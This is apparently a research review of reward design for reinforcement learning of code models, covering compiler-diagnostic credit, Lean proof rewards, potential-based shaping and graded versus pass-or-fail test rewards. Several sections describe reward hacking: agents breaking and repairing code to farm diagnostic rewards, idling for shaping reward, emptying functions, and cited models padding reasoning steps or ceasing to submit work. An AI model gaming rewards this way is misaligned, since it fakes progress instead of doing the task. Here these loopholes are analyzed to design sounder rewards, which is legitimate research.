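| Target of the advantage | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| First difference from the reference | 82.1% | 68.9% |
| Last difference | 80.2% | 67.5% |
| Random point in the executed code | 79.6% | 67.1% |
| Whole program | 79.0% | 67.4% |

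Moving the target from the first difference to the last lost more than half of the gain on HumanEval and nearly all of it on MBPP. This is a concern because compilers often report an error later in the program than its cause. However, the differences are small, and Kumar and colleagues do not report repeated runs. The scores in the last row are also identical to those of their plain GRPO baseline, which lacked the structural hints in EGCA's prompts. The hints may account for part of EGCA's advantage over the baseline.

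EGCA's formula also has the sign problem described earlier. Suppose a program passes 80% of its tests in a group that averages 50%. Its advantage is +0.3, and the formula puts all of it on the first faulty piece of code, which makes the model more likely to repeat the fault. A safer rule would put only negative advantages on the fault and spread positive ones over the whole program.

### When the named line is not the faulty one

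The opening function and the `merge` function from the discussion of error counts contain four faults for which the compiler's main location is misleading:

| Fault | Primary location | Other locations in the diagnostic | Where a repair goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `isize` declared instead of `usize` | line 8 | return type on line 3; suggested fix on line 8 | line 7 |
| Missing brace after the loop | end of the file, line 12 | opening braces on lines 4 and 6 | line 9 |
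| Missing import of `HashMap` | lines 2 to 5 | suggested fix at the top of the file | a new line at the top |
| `more` used after the loop consumed it | line 10 | loop on line 6 | line 6 |

In the first case, a whole-program penalty reaches the wrong type on line 7, while a line-level penalty misses it. The penalties that the whole-program method puts on correct lines may also average out over many groups. A misplaced line-level penalty is less likely to, because the compiler reports the same kind of mistake in the same place every time.

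Missing code is even harder to penalize, because no existing line contains the fault. The missing import causes a small cascade of four errors, and penalizing them teaches the model to avoid `HashMap` instead of importing it. For the missing brace, the right token to penalize would be the first one on line 10, where the model moved on without closing the loop. The compiler instead reports the error at the end of the file, because more statements could still belong to the loop. Python before version 3.10 often reported an unclosed bracket as a syntax error on a later line, while newer versions point to the opening bracket. Neither location is necessarily where the closing bracket should have gone.

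*Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives credit to code that works, which avoids having to assign blame for code that is missing. When a test clicks a button on a generated web page and gets the right result, the method traces which functions ran. It then reinforces the tokens in those functions more strongly if the page has a positive advantage and penalizes them less if it has a negative one. A compiler error provides no such trace, but this approach could work for programs that compile and pass some of their tests.

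Secondary locations and suggested fixes could help with some errors. For the ownership error, the secondary location is the loop that consumed `more`, where the repair goes. For the missing import, the suggested fix shows the missing line and where it belongs. They do not help with the type error, where splitting the penalty between lines 3 and 8 would only penalize more correct code. None of the training studies described here reports using either kind of information, so its value is untested.

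A developer could extend RLTF's categories to individual rule codes by collecting faulty programs with known repairs and measuring how often each repair changes the named line. Rules that usually name the right line would get line-level penalties, and the others would get a whole-program penalty. Rules against needless parentheses and calls to a weak hash function would probably get line-level penalties, because the named code is itself the problem. Line-level credit may therefore suit many analyzer warnings better than it suits type errors. Liu and colleagues sorted Python's errors by hand, so RLTF's own list would need similar work for each new language.

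### Long lines and short lines

The number of penalized tokens also depends on where the model breaks its lines. Suppose the model puts the faulty six-token statement in the 60-token program on a 30-token line with other statements. Without rescaling, the total penalty grows from −6 to −30, although the fault is the same. With rescaling, the total stays at −60, but each token on the line gets −2 instead of −10, and 80% of the penalty now falls on correct code. If the whole program is on one line, line-level credit is the same as a whole-program penalty.

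Rescaling also makes the penalty grow with the program's length. A six-token fault in a 600-token program would get −100 per token, enough to make training unstable without a cap.

Using column positions makes the penalty depend less on line breaks, but the marked span may cover too little code. For the type error, the compiler marks only the variable `i` on line 8. The penalty could instead cover whole statements, but finding them requires a parser, which may fail on broken code. In Li and colleagues' experiment, statements did almost as well as lines on Python but clearly worse on Java.

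### The first failing step in a proof

Proof assistants locate errors more reliably because they check a proof step by step. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) used the Lean proof assistant to train two 7-billion-parameter models. A Lean proof consists of commands called tactics, each of which transforms or solves part of what remains to be proved.

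If the proof succeeds, every tactic gets a reward of 1. If it fails, tactics before the first error get −0.05, and the failing tactic and all later ones get −0.1. Later tactics count as failures because the model wrote them after an invalid step. The training code then subtracts the group's success rate from each tactic's reward and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage. It does this only on the tactic's first token, which normally names the command.

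For example, suppose two of eight proofs succeed, and a failed proof has five tactics, and the third is the first to fail. Its whole-proof advantage is −0.58. The first tokens of the two valid tactics get a further −0.30, for a total of −0.88, and those of the other three get a further −0.35, for a total of −0.93. Training thus discourages the valid tactics almost as strongly as the invalid ones.

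The table shows the percentage of theorems that one of the models, STP-Lean, proved within 32 or 64 attempts on MiniF2F and ProofNet. MiniF2F contains mostly competition-level problems, and ProofNet contains undergraduate-level problems.

| Training reward | MiniF2F, 32 | MiniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof only | 55.7 | 57.9 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| + tactics, same penalty before and after the error | 57.7 | 58.7 | 17.6 | 18.1 |
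| + tactics, later valid tactics count as valid | 56.4 | 58.2 | 17.4 | 18.3 |
| + tactics, full method | 57.1 | 59.2 | 18.6 | 19.0 |

The full method matched or beat the whole-proof reward in every column. However, much of the gain on MiniF2F remained when every tactic in a failed proof got the same penalty, which removes information about where the error was. The full method scored 0.6 points lower than that version in one column and 0.5 to 1.0 points higher in the others. Locating the error may therefore help a little, but part of the benefit seems to come from the extra weight on the tokens that choose a tactic. Applying the tactic rewards to all of a tactic's tokens instead of only the first lowered scores in all four columns.

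Even Lean can report an error after the step that caused it, because a tactic can be valid and still lead to a dead end. Program verifiers such as Dafny have a similar problem. To prove that a loop works, Dafny often needs an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop. If the model leaves it out, Dafny may report that it cannot prove the function's promised result, and there is no line to penalize for the missing invariant. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model on Dafny's feedback by scoring each program as a whole, with partial credit for programs that build but do not verify.

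## Rewarding the change in diagnostics after each edit

When a model writes a program in one go, the compiler or analyzer runs once, at the end. A coding agent edits a file, runs a tool, reads the report and edits again, so training can reward the change from one report to the next. This reward works even when the tool points to the wrong line.

A simple design pays 0.5 for each diagnostic that an edit removes and charges nothing for adding one:

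```
r = 0.5 × max(0, diagnostics before the edit − diagnostics after it)
```

Suppose the agent also gets a final reward of 1 for passing the tests. It gets no penalty for adding an unused variable, which triggers a warning, and then earns 0.5 for deleting it. Doing this ten times earns 5.0 and leaves the program unchanged, while repairing one real fault and passing the tests earns only 1.5. Cascading errors increase the reward per round. In the repaired version of `merge`, deleting the import of `HashMap` causes four errors, so restoring it earns 2.0.

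The same problem appeared in a 1998 experiment, which Klassen (2016) quotes in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

### Charging for new diagnostics

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper those slides explain, worked out which extra rewards are safe to add. Their method, potential-based shaping, assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the usual reward plus

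```
F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)
```

The learner multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, once for each step the reward is delayed. With γ = 1, delay does not reduce the reward.

For a coding agent, the state includes the current program, and the potential could be −0.5 times the number of diagnostics for that program. With γ = 1, removing a diagnostic adds 0.5 to the reward and introducing one subtracts 0.5. The table shows an agent repairing `merge`, then deleting and restoring the import.

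| Edit | Errors | Reward without a charge | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the missing brace | 1 → 4 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Add the import | 4 → 2 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Copy `more` and `word` before use | 2 → 0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Delete the import | 0 → 4 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Restore the import | 4 → 0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Total | | +4.0 | +0.5 |

The last two edits add 2.0 to the first total and nothing to the second. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the general formula. Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. Over N steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

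```
γ^N × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)
```

With γ = 1, any series of edits that returns to its starting program adds up to zero, however long it is.

Ng and colleagues proved that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. They also proved a converse: any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless one assumes more about the environment. The guarantee depends on several conditions:

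- The potential depends only on the state, which has to include everything used to calculate it.
- The shaping term uses the same γ as the learner.
- If γ is 1, every episode eventually ends, whatever the agent does, and no rewards follow.
- The potential counts as zero once the episode has ended.

Grześ shows why the last condition matters. In his example, one ending has a real reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a real reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without discounting, the shaped rewards are 1,000 and 110, so the agent learns to choose the worse ending.

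Setting the final potential to zero gives an agent a shaping reward even for giving up. An agent that starts with 20 diagnostics and stops without repairing any moves from a potential of −10 to zero and receives +10. An agent that starts with the same 20 and repairs them all receives +10 for the repairs. Both get the same total from shaping, so only the real reward distinguishes between them.

This also means that potential-based shaping cannot make an agent prefer clean code. If the real reward depends only on tests, an agent that passes them with ten warnings does as well as one that passes them with none. A developer who wants clean code has to include it in the final reward and can use the potential only to guide learning.

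### Choosing a potential

The theorem allows any function of the state as the potential, but some potentials guide the agent better than others. In `merge`, adding the brace is the right first step, but it earns −1.5. An agent can still learn to add it if it takes later rewards into account.

The score that combined the compiler's phase with the error count avoids this. The four versions of `merge` scored 0.5, 1.2, 2.33 and 4. Using these values as potentials gives the three repairs rewards of +0.70, +1.13 and +1.67.

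According to Klassen, the ideal potential of a state is the total future reward an agent can expect if it acts optimally from then on. In one of his examples, an agent has to collect numbered flags in order on a grid, and the potential estimates the remaining distance based on how many flags the agent has collected. For code, the compiler's phases can be used in a similar way to the flags.

A good potential gives the learner a head start. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that for methods that learn a value for each action in each state, giving the learner shaping rewards leads to the same updates as adding the potential to its initial estimates instead.

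A similar limit applies to PPO. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by Φ(s) and the average value of that state by the same amount, so the advantage, which is the difference between the two, stays the same. Shaping would therefore change nothing if PPO's critic already predicted future rewards perfectly, and it can help only while the critic's predictions are still poor.

### Compiler and language-server feedback

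*Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (Zhang, 2025) applies this idea to coding agents. A language server is a program that supplies code editors with definitions, types and diagnostics. Zhang's method, RLCSF, comes with Lanser-CLI, software that connects an agent to a language server and records the result of each action. The current version, revised in May 2026, uses Pyright, a type checker for Python.

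The potential after step t is

```
Φ_t = −w_D × D_t + w_S × S_t + w_A × A_t
```

and the reward is

```
r_t = γ × Φ_t − Φ_(t−1) − w_E × E_t
```

| Symbol | Meaning | Weight in Zhang's examples |
|---|---|---|
| D | number of diagnostics | 0.5 |
| S | how ready a planned edit is to be applied safely, from 0 to 1 | 0.4 |
| A | confidence that the tool has found the code the agent meant, from 0 to 1 | 0.1 |
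| E | 1 if the tool reports an error such as a conflicting edit, otherwise 0 | 0.5 |

In the sample record, an agent previews renaming the function `load_data` to `read_data`. The number of diagnostics falls from 5 to 2, S rises from 0 to 1, and A rises from 0.70 to 0.94. There is no tool error, and γ is 1. The reward is

```
0.5 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.24 = 1.924
```

In a second example, the diagnostics stay at 7 and the edit fails because of a conflict, so the reward is −0.5.

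Zhang proves that the reward is never negative when γ is 1, no component gets worse and no tool error occurs. The proof does not cover edits that improve some components and worsen others. With these weights, raising both S and A from 0 to 1 exactly cancels the penalty for one new diagnostic. Since the diagnostic part is a plain count, replacing one warning with another also brings no penalty.

Each record has a scope, which can be the whole project, one file or part of a file. RLCSF credits a change in diagnostics only if the scope stays the same. Otherwise, an agent could switch from a file with 20 diagnostics to one with 2 and earn a reward of 9.0 without repairing anything.

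However, this rule can again let an agent earn rewards by repeatedly adding and removing the same fault. Suppose an agent removes a diagnostic from file A while checking that file and receives a reward of 0.5. It then switches to checking file B, puts the fault back into file A, and returns to checking file A. The switches earn no reward because the scope changed, and the new fault brings no penalty because it is outside file B. The agent can now repair file A again for another 0.5. Zhang allows the evaluator to fix one scope in advance. Using the whole project as that scope would prevent these repeated rewards, although the tool might take longer to run.

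The penalty for tool errors is outside the theorem for another reason. It depends on what happened during a step, and later rewards do not cancel it. Suppose an agent can either stop with a reward of 0 or try an edit that has a 20% chance of solving the task, for a reward of 1, and otherwise causes a tool error. Trying is worth 0.2 on average without the penalty and −0.2 with it, so the penalty makes stopping the better choice. Zhang acknowledges that the penalty may shift the optimal policy and treats it as a deliberate design choice. It may be worth including if failed edits do harm, but then avoiding them is part of the agent's goal.

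The paper doesn't test whether RLCSF helps an agent learn. It contains the software design, two propositions with proof sketches and some worked examples, but no training runs, and so no comparison of agents trained with and without the reward. RLCSF's practical advantage is that its records make rewards reproducible. They include the tool's version and settings, so a developer can recalculate a reward later without running the language server again.

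### Standing still among 20 diagnostics

When γ is below 1, the reward has another odd property. Take RLCSF's diagnostic part alone, with 20 diagnostics and γ = 0.99. The potential is −10. If the agent changes nothing, it receives

```
0.99 × (−10) − (−10) = +0.1
```

The agent earns 0.1 at every step for doing nothing. *Reward Machines* (2020) has a similar case, in which a simulated agent that has to fetch coffee earns 0.09 per step for making no progress.

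The theorem still holds because waiting reduces the value of the later repair. If the agent removes all 20 diagnostics at once, it receives +10. If it first waits for ten steps, the discounted rewards for waiting add up to 0.96, but the later repair is worth only 10 × 0.99^10, or 9.04, so the total is still 10. A final reward of 1 for passing the tests also loses about 10% of its value during the wait, so the agent does better by starting at once.

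The calculation holds only if the learner also discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99. If the training code adds up a trajectory's rewards without discounting, 100 idle steps add 10 to the total and the repair still adds another 10, so waiting before the repair gives a higher total. A developer who uses GRPO on undiscounted totals should therefore set γ to 1 in the shaping term.

### When the whole trajectory gets one score

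An agent's trajectory is the full series of its actions and their results. In its usual form, GRPO adds up the rewards along each trajectory and compares the totals within the rollout group. For a repair task, all agents in the group start from the same faulty program, so Φ(first state) is the same for all of them. With γ = 1 and a final potential of zero, an agent whose real reward is R_i gets

```
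shaped total = R_i + 0 − Φ(first state) = R_i + c
```

where c is the same for every agent. Adding c to every total raises the group's mean by c, so each agent's difference from the mean stays the same, and so does the standard deviation. The advantages therefore do not change at all.

Suppose four agents each start with 20 diagnostics and only the first passes the tests. Their real rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their shaped totals are 11, 10, 10 and 10. Either set of rewards gives the first agent an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. If all four fail, their shaped totals are all 10, and the group still provides no signal. Running the analyzer after every edit therefore takes time without changing the update.

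The reward carries information if the training code leaves out the final correction and keeps the potential of the last program. The total then becomes

```
R_i − 0.5 × (diagnostics left at the end) + c
```

Agents that leave fewer diagnostics now score higher, even when they all fail the tests. But this is simply a penalty on the final count. The reports in between still make no difference, and the guarantee no longer applies. Suppose two agents start from a program with five diagnostics:

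| Agent | Real reward | Diagnostics left | Total, final potential zero | Total, final potential kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 1 | 4 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Empties the function | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Keeping the final potential makes the empty function the better choice. A developer who wants this signal could run the analyzer once at the end and use the same safeguards as for any other count, such as a test gate.

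*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately gives up the guarantee. It keeps the final potential because doing so can speed up learning more, and relies on the rest of its training procedure to recover the optimal policy.

The starting point also matters. When agents write a program from scratch and then revise it, a training script might take the first draft as the first state, so each agent's starting potential depends on its own work. If the final potential is kept, an agent that writes a draft with 12 diagnostics and reduces them to 2 earns 5.0, while an agent whose first draft has only 2 earns nothing for leaving it alone. As in the break-and-repair loop, the agent is rewarded for fixing problems it introduced, but here it introduces them before the first measurement. Starting from the task description, which is the same for every agent, removes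 the incentive to write a worse first draft.

### Scoring each edit separately

Some methods use the reward for each step directly instead of summing the rewards first. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) trains a search agent this way. After each search, another model produces a response from the evidence collected so far, and the agent's reward is the change in the response's score since the previous search. A coding agent could likewise receive the change in diagnostics after each edit as its reward.

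Step rewards can affect training under GRPO, but normalizing them separately can upset the balance between penalties and rewards. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) describes MT-GRPO, a variant that normalizes the rewards at each turn within the group. An action's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards from that turn onward, plus an advantage for the final outcome.

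Suppose four agents make two edits each, with −0.5 times the diagnostic count as the potential, and all have the same final outcome:

| Agent | Reward, first edit | Reward, second edit | Advantage of the first edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes ten diagnostics, then changes nothing | +5.0 | 0 | +1.15 |
| Adds one diagnostic, then removes it | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.01 |
| Changes nothing (two agents) | 0 | 0 | −1.08 each |

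The agent that breaks and repairs the program gets almost as large an advantage as the one that removes ten diagnostics. The large repair raises the standard deviation of the first turn's rewards to 2.25, which shrinks the penalty for adding a diagnostic. In the second turn, the standard deviation is only 0.22, which enlarges the reward for removing it. Dividing the rewards from all turns by the same number would keep the penalty and the reward equal in size, so breaking and repairing the program would score the same as doing nothing.

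Another difficulty is that many edits do not change the number of diagnostics. An agent may read files, write a helper function and update several calls before a diagnostic disappears. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) reports a similar problem in written reasoning. It rewarded each step by the change in average accuracy, but accuracy stayed the same across most steps, leaving few useful rewards. The method therefore looks ahead to the next significant change and gives earlier steps a reduced share of it.

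Sharing rewards with earlier steps in this way could give an agent a net reward for repeatedly breaking and repairing code. Suppose each earlier step gets half the reward of the step after it. An agent adds a diagnostic, makes two edits that leave the diagnostics unchanged, and then removes the diagnostic. The rewards are −0.5, +0.125, +0.25 and +0.5, which total +0.375. The agent can repeat this as often as the step limit allows if it breaks the code again immediately after each repair.

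### Agents that learned to collect step rewards

Training experiments with other kinds of step reward show that models find such loopholes. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math problems with PPO. A correct answer earned a reward, and a second model added a score for every reasoning step. The trained model wrote more and more steps that contributed nothing, some consisting of a single word or an emoji. The rewards for one such response totaled about 146. The model ended up less accurate than when it was trained with only the reward for correct answers.

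One of their remedies, called Delta, uses the difference between neighboring steps' scores, so adding steps no longer raises the total without limit. Another, called Clip, caps each step's reward at zero. Gao and colleagues report that both made training more stable for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. This supports using differences, but the scores came from a learned model scoring math, so the result is only weak evidence of how well compiler diagnostics would guide an agent.

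A student project for a Stanford course in 2026 comes closer to code repair. The students trained a small network with about 7,000 parameters to direct a 7-billion-parameter coding model, which did not change during training. At each of up to 20 steps per task, the network chose one of eight actions, such as editing the program, writing a test, running the tests or submitting the result.

The students compared three rewards. The first paid 1 for submitting a program that passed the available tests, and the second also subtracted a small cost for computation. The third added eight step rewards and penalties to the first, including these:

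| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| First test run after an edit | +0.02 |
| Each reduction of one in the number of failing tests | +0.05 |
| New valid test | +0.05 |
| New test that catches an existing bug | +0.10 |
| Repeated action | −0.02 |

The network was trained five times with each reward, with a different random seed each time, and evaluated on 29 problems from HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. The share of problems solved is an average across the seeds that leaves out extreme results.

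| Reward | Problems solved | Steps per task | Steps spent running tests | Steps spent submitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final result only | 73.6% | 6.4 | 8–9% | 15% |
| Final result minus cost | 78.2% | 5.2 | 8% | 19% |
| Final result plus step rewards | 0% | 14.5 | 31% | 4% |

With the step rewards, all five networks ended up solving none of the held-out problems, though four of them had solved 80% to 90% of a smaller sample early in training. The coding model was unchanged and solved about 79% of the problems on its own, so the networks probably scored zero because they stopped submitting work.

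The reward for running tests cannot explain the collapse alone. An agent that alternates between editing and testing for 20 steps collects only 0.20. A valid new test that catches the existing bug earns 0.15, so ten of them could earn 1.5 before deductions if the agent leaves the bug in place. This is more than the reward of 1 for a correct submission. The students had already restricted the test-running reward to the first run after each edit, but that did not prevent the collapse.

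The list also rewards reducing the number of failing tests without penalizing an increase, so it has the same flaw as the simple diagnostic reward. The students did not test potential-based shaping or remove the step rewards one at a time. Their study is a small course project with one set of step rewards, and they also used the 29 evaluation problems to monitor training. All five runs ended the same way, which is good evidence that this particular reward fails, but the study does not show how a reward based on compiler diagnostics would perform.

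## Whether graded scores train better models than pass-or-fail scores

A fair test of grading would train the same model twice, with the same tool, tasks, and amount of training, once with a pass-or-fail reward for an empty report and once with a graded reward based on the number of findings. None of the studies described so far did this. The closest published comparison uses Pylint, but its rewards differ in what they measure as well as in how finely they are graded.

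### Pylint scores against four other rewards

Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, trained two diffusion language models, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder 7B. Most language models write a program from left to right, one token at a time. A diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many passes, in any order. Both models learned with a version of GRPO that sampled ten programs per task, and each run used one of five rewards:

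| Reward | Score | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 1 if the response contains code | pass-or-fail |
| Syntax | 1 if Python can parse the code | pass-or-fail |
| Pylint | Pylint's score divided by 10, if the code parses | graded |
| Similarity | resemblance to a reference solution in wording and structure | graded |
| Tests | share of tests passed, or 1 for passing them all | unclear |

The next table shows the percentage of problems each trained model solved on HumanEval and on LiveCodeBench, a harder collection of recent programming-contest problems.

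| Reward | DiffuCoder, HumanEval | DiffuCoder, LiveCodeBench | Dream-Coder, HumanEval | Dream-Coder, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 53.9 | 14.9 | 69.1 | 3.6 |
| Format | 65.2 | 14.0 | 68.3 | 8.1 |
| Syntax | 52.0 | 7.3 | 67.5 | 7.7 |
| Pylint | 67.1 | 15.5 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Similarity | 65.7 | 13.8 | 70.3 | 7.5 |

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that static checking is the most reliable of the rewards that do not run the code. For DiffuCoder, it gave the best result on both benchmarks.

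The syntax and Pylint rows are the closest comparison between a pass-or-fail reward and a graded one. DiffuCoder scored 15 points higher on HumanEval with the Pylint reward than with the syntax reward, and its LiveCodeBench score was more than twice as high. Dream-Coder scored 3.4 points higher on HumanEval with the Pylint reward, but its LiveCodeBench score was only about half as high.

Even DiffuCoder's gain may not come from grading. Pylint checks for many problems that a parser ignores, so the Pylint reward contains more information. A pass-or-fail reward for a clean Pylint report would have used the same information, but no run included one.

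### How firm the Pylint result is

The format reward checks only that the response contains some code, yet the model trained on it came within 1.9 points of the Pylint-trained model on HumanEval, or about three of the 164 problems. Ouyang and colleagues found that DiffuCoder's format score quickly rose to nearly 1 during training, after which the model could gain little more from a format reward. The format-trained model may therefore be close to the model they started with. If so, the Pylint reward barely improved DiffuCoder on HumanEval, and the test reward made it worse. The paper does not report the starting model's score, which would settle this.

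On LiveCodeBench, the Pylint reward leads the test reward by 0.6 points. That would be about six problems even on the full collection of 1,055, where a score near 15% would have a standard error of about 1.1 points. All runs used the same random seed, so the results do not show how much scores vary between runs.

A second experiment suggests that scores can vary a lot. During training, Ouyang and colleagues revealed part of the reference solution and let the model fill in the rest. These are some of the results for DiffuCoder:

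| Reward | Tokens revealed at random | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | none | 53.9 | 14.9 |
| Tests | 25% | 68.1 | 16.3 |
| Tests | 50% | 54.5 | 14.7 |
| Pylint | none | 67.1 | 15.5 |
| Pylint | 25% | 67.7 | 14.6 |
| Pylint | 50% | 40.4 | 16.2 |

With a quarter of the tokens revealed, the test reward led to higher scores than the Pylint reward on both benchmarks. Revealing half instead lowered the Pylint-trained model's HumanEval score by 27 points but raised its LiveCodeBench score. Because one setting can change a score this much, a 13-point gap between two single runs is weak evidence that either reward is better.

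The scoring rule also complicates the comparison, because a problem counts as solved only if three separate attempts all pass. If attempts are independent, a model that solves a problem in 80% of them gets credit 51% of the time, and raising its success rate to 95% increases that to 86%. A reward that makes a model more consistent can therefore raise the score without enabling it to solve anything new. The attempts used a low sampling temperature, which makes them more alike and so reduces this effect.

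The paper also describes the test reward inconsistently. The introduction calls it binary, but the formal definition gives the share of tests passed. If the definition is right, the test reward was graded too, so its low HumanEval score can't show whether grading helps.

Pylint's lead depends on the difficulty of the training tasks. Ouyang and colleagues divided the tasks into easy, medium and hard sets, and the results above come from the hard set. On the medium set, combinations of several rewards did best, scoring up to 16.2% on LiveCodeBench. On the easy set, similarity gave the best HumanEval score of any single reward, at 63.2%. They attribute Pylint's lead on the hard set to the fact that programs rarely pass tests on hard tasks, so the test reward is almost always near zero while the Pylint score still varies. This explanation is consistent with how GRPO works, but the evidence for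 it comes from only one run per setting.

The same paper's results are less encouraging when the analyzer is combined with tests, as a developer would normally do. Adding the Pylint score to a combination of format, syntax and tests changed DiffuCoder's LiveCodeBench score from 10.7 to 10.8. Dream-Coder's fell from 9.3 to 3.9, although its HumanEval score rose from 67.1 to 70.3. With DiffuCoder, every combination did worse on LiveCodeBench than tests alone. During training, the total reward rose mainly because the models improved on the easy parts of the reward, while the test score stayed low.

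### Passing some tests against passing all of them

*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a much cleaner comparison of pass-or-fail and graded rewards, because both use the same test results and differ only in the grading. The pass-or-fail reward is 1 if a program passes every test, and the graded reward is the share of tests it passes. These rewards come from tests, not from compiler or analyzer diagnostics.

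They trained three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters on 3,521 Python problems and tested them on 403 others. Each run lasted 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 programs per problem. All three models used GRPO, and one also used RLOO, a similar method that does not divide by the standard deviation:

```
A_i = r_i − (mean reward of the other programs in the group)
```

The table gives the percentage of test problems solved with one attempt and with 16.

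| Model and method | 1 attempt, pass-or-fail | 1 attempt, graded | 16 attempts, pass-or-fail | 16 attempts, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With one attempt, the two rewards were nearly tied in three comparisons, and the pass-or-fail reward was 2.2 points ahead in the fourth. With 16 attempts, the pass-or-fail reward was ahead in all four, by 1.7 to 2.3 points. Each of these gaps is small. For the first row, Li and colleagues list 15 test problems that only the pass-or-fail model solved and 8 that only the graded model solved. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 21% of the time. But the pass-or-fail reward's lead in all four comparisons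 with 16 attempts suggests that partial credit may slightly narrow the range of problems a model can solve.

The graded reward sped up early learning in the first comparison, but the pass-or-fail reward caught up. The early lead was smaller with RLOO, and Li and colleagues suggest that this is because GRPO divides by the standard deviation and RLOO does not. If 15 programs pass half of the tests and one passes 60%, GRPO gives the best program an advantage of +3.87, the same as for a single complete success among 15 failures. RLOO gives it +0.1, compared with +1 for the complete success.

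By the end of training, the models trained with the two rewards also solved nearly the same problems. In the first comparison, both models solved 2,650 of the training problems and both failed 774. Of the other 97, the model trained with the pass-or-fail reward solved 52 and the one trained with the graded reward solved 45.

### What partial credit does to a correct solution

The graded reward produced more varied scores. Among groups whose programs did not all score the same, 77.5% had at least three different scores. Li and colleagues therefore checked whether the resulting updates pushed the model towards correct programs.

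They took an early version of the model from a graded GRPO run and chose 392 tasks on which none of its 16 programs passed every test. For each task, they also had a correct solution written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The check had three steps:

1. Calculate the advantages of the 16 programs from the share of tests each one passes.
2. Make one small update to the model with these advantages.
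3. Measure how much the update changes the probability that the model writes the correct solution, which was not among the 16 programs.

The changes clustered near zero. A pass-or-fail reward would have produced no update for these groups, so partial credit helped little here but did no clear harm on average. When Li and colleagues added a reworded correct solution to the group, the update raised the probability of the original solution noticeably more, with either reward.

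Repeating the check with one program at a time on 20 of the tasks showed that, in many groups, some programs' updates made the correct solution more likely while others made it less likely, so their effects largely canceled out.

One reason is that a wrong program can pass more tests than a nearly correct one. In one task, a program has to compute, for every cell in a grid, the product of all the other cells modulo 12,345. One attempt multiplied all the cells into one huge number and divided it by each cell. This passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, but fixing it would require a different method. Another attempt was closer to the correct method but passed fewer tests because of a small logical error. The graded reward reinforced the first attempt and penalized the second.

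To find out how common this was, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare the failed programs with the correct solutions. It classed some as nearly correct and others as having a wrong approach, such as using an unsuitable algorithm, relying on patterns in the tests or being too slow. Both kinds appeared in 318 of the 392 groups. In 116 of those 318 (36.5%), the best-scoring program with a wrong approach passed more tests than the best-scoring nearly correct one. In 225 of all 392 groups (57.4%), at least one program with a wrong approach had a positive advantage while a nearly correct one had a negative advantage.

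The first figure seems fairly reliable, since it ranged from 28.8% to 37.4% with seven other combinations of judge and instructions. It also means that the nearly correct program did at least as well in most groups, so the share of tests passed does contain some information about how close a program is to being correct. The second figure fell to between 21.5% and 41.9% with the other combinations. Its threshold is also low, because a group counts if it has just two such programs among 16.

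### A graded reward that beat pass-or-fail

The best evidence for partial credit comes from *VeRPO* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which also used tests. *VeRPO* trained Qwen3-8B on about 7,400 problems, with ten responses per problem. In the main experiment, the model had up to four turns to solve each problem and saw the test results after each turn.

VeRPO gives every program a score for the tests it passes, but some tests count for more than others. With ρ for the share of programs in the group that pass a test, the weight of the test is roughly

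```
weight = exp(−2 × ρ) / (number of tests with a similar ρ)
```

The exponential gives more weight to tests that few programs pass. The division stops a large number of easy tests from outweighing a few hard ones. In one of the paper's examples, a problem has 100 easy tests, which 95% of programs pass, and ten hard ones, which 20% pass:

| Program | Easy tests passed | Hard tests passed | Share of all tests | VeRPO score |
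|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| B | 50 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

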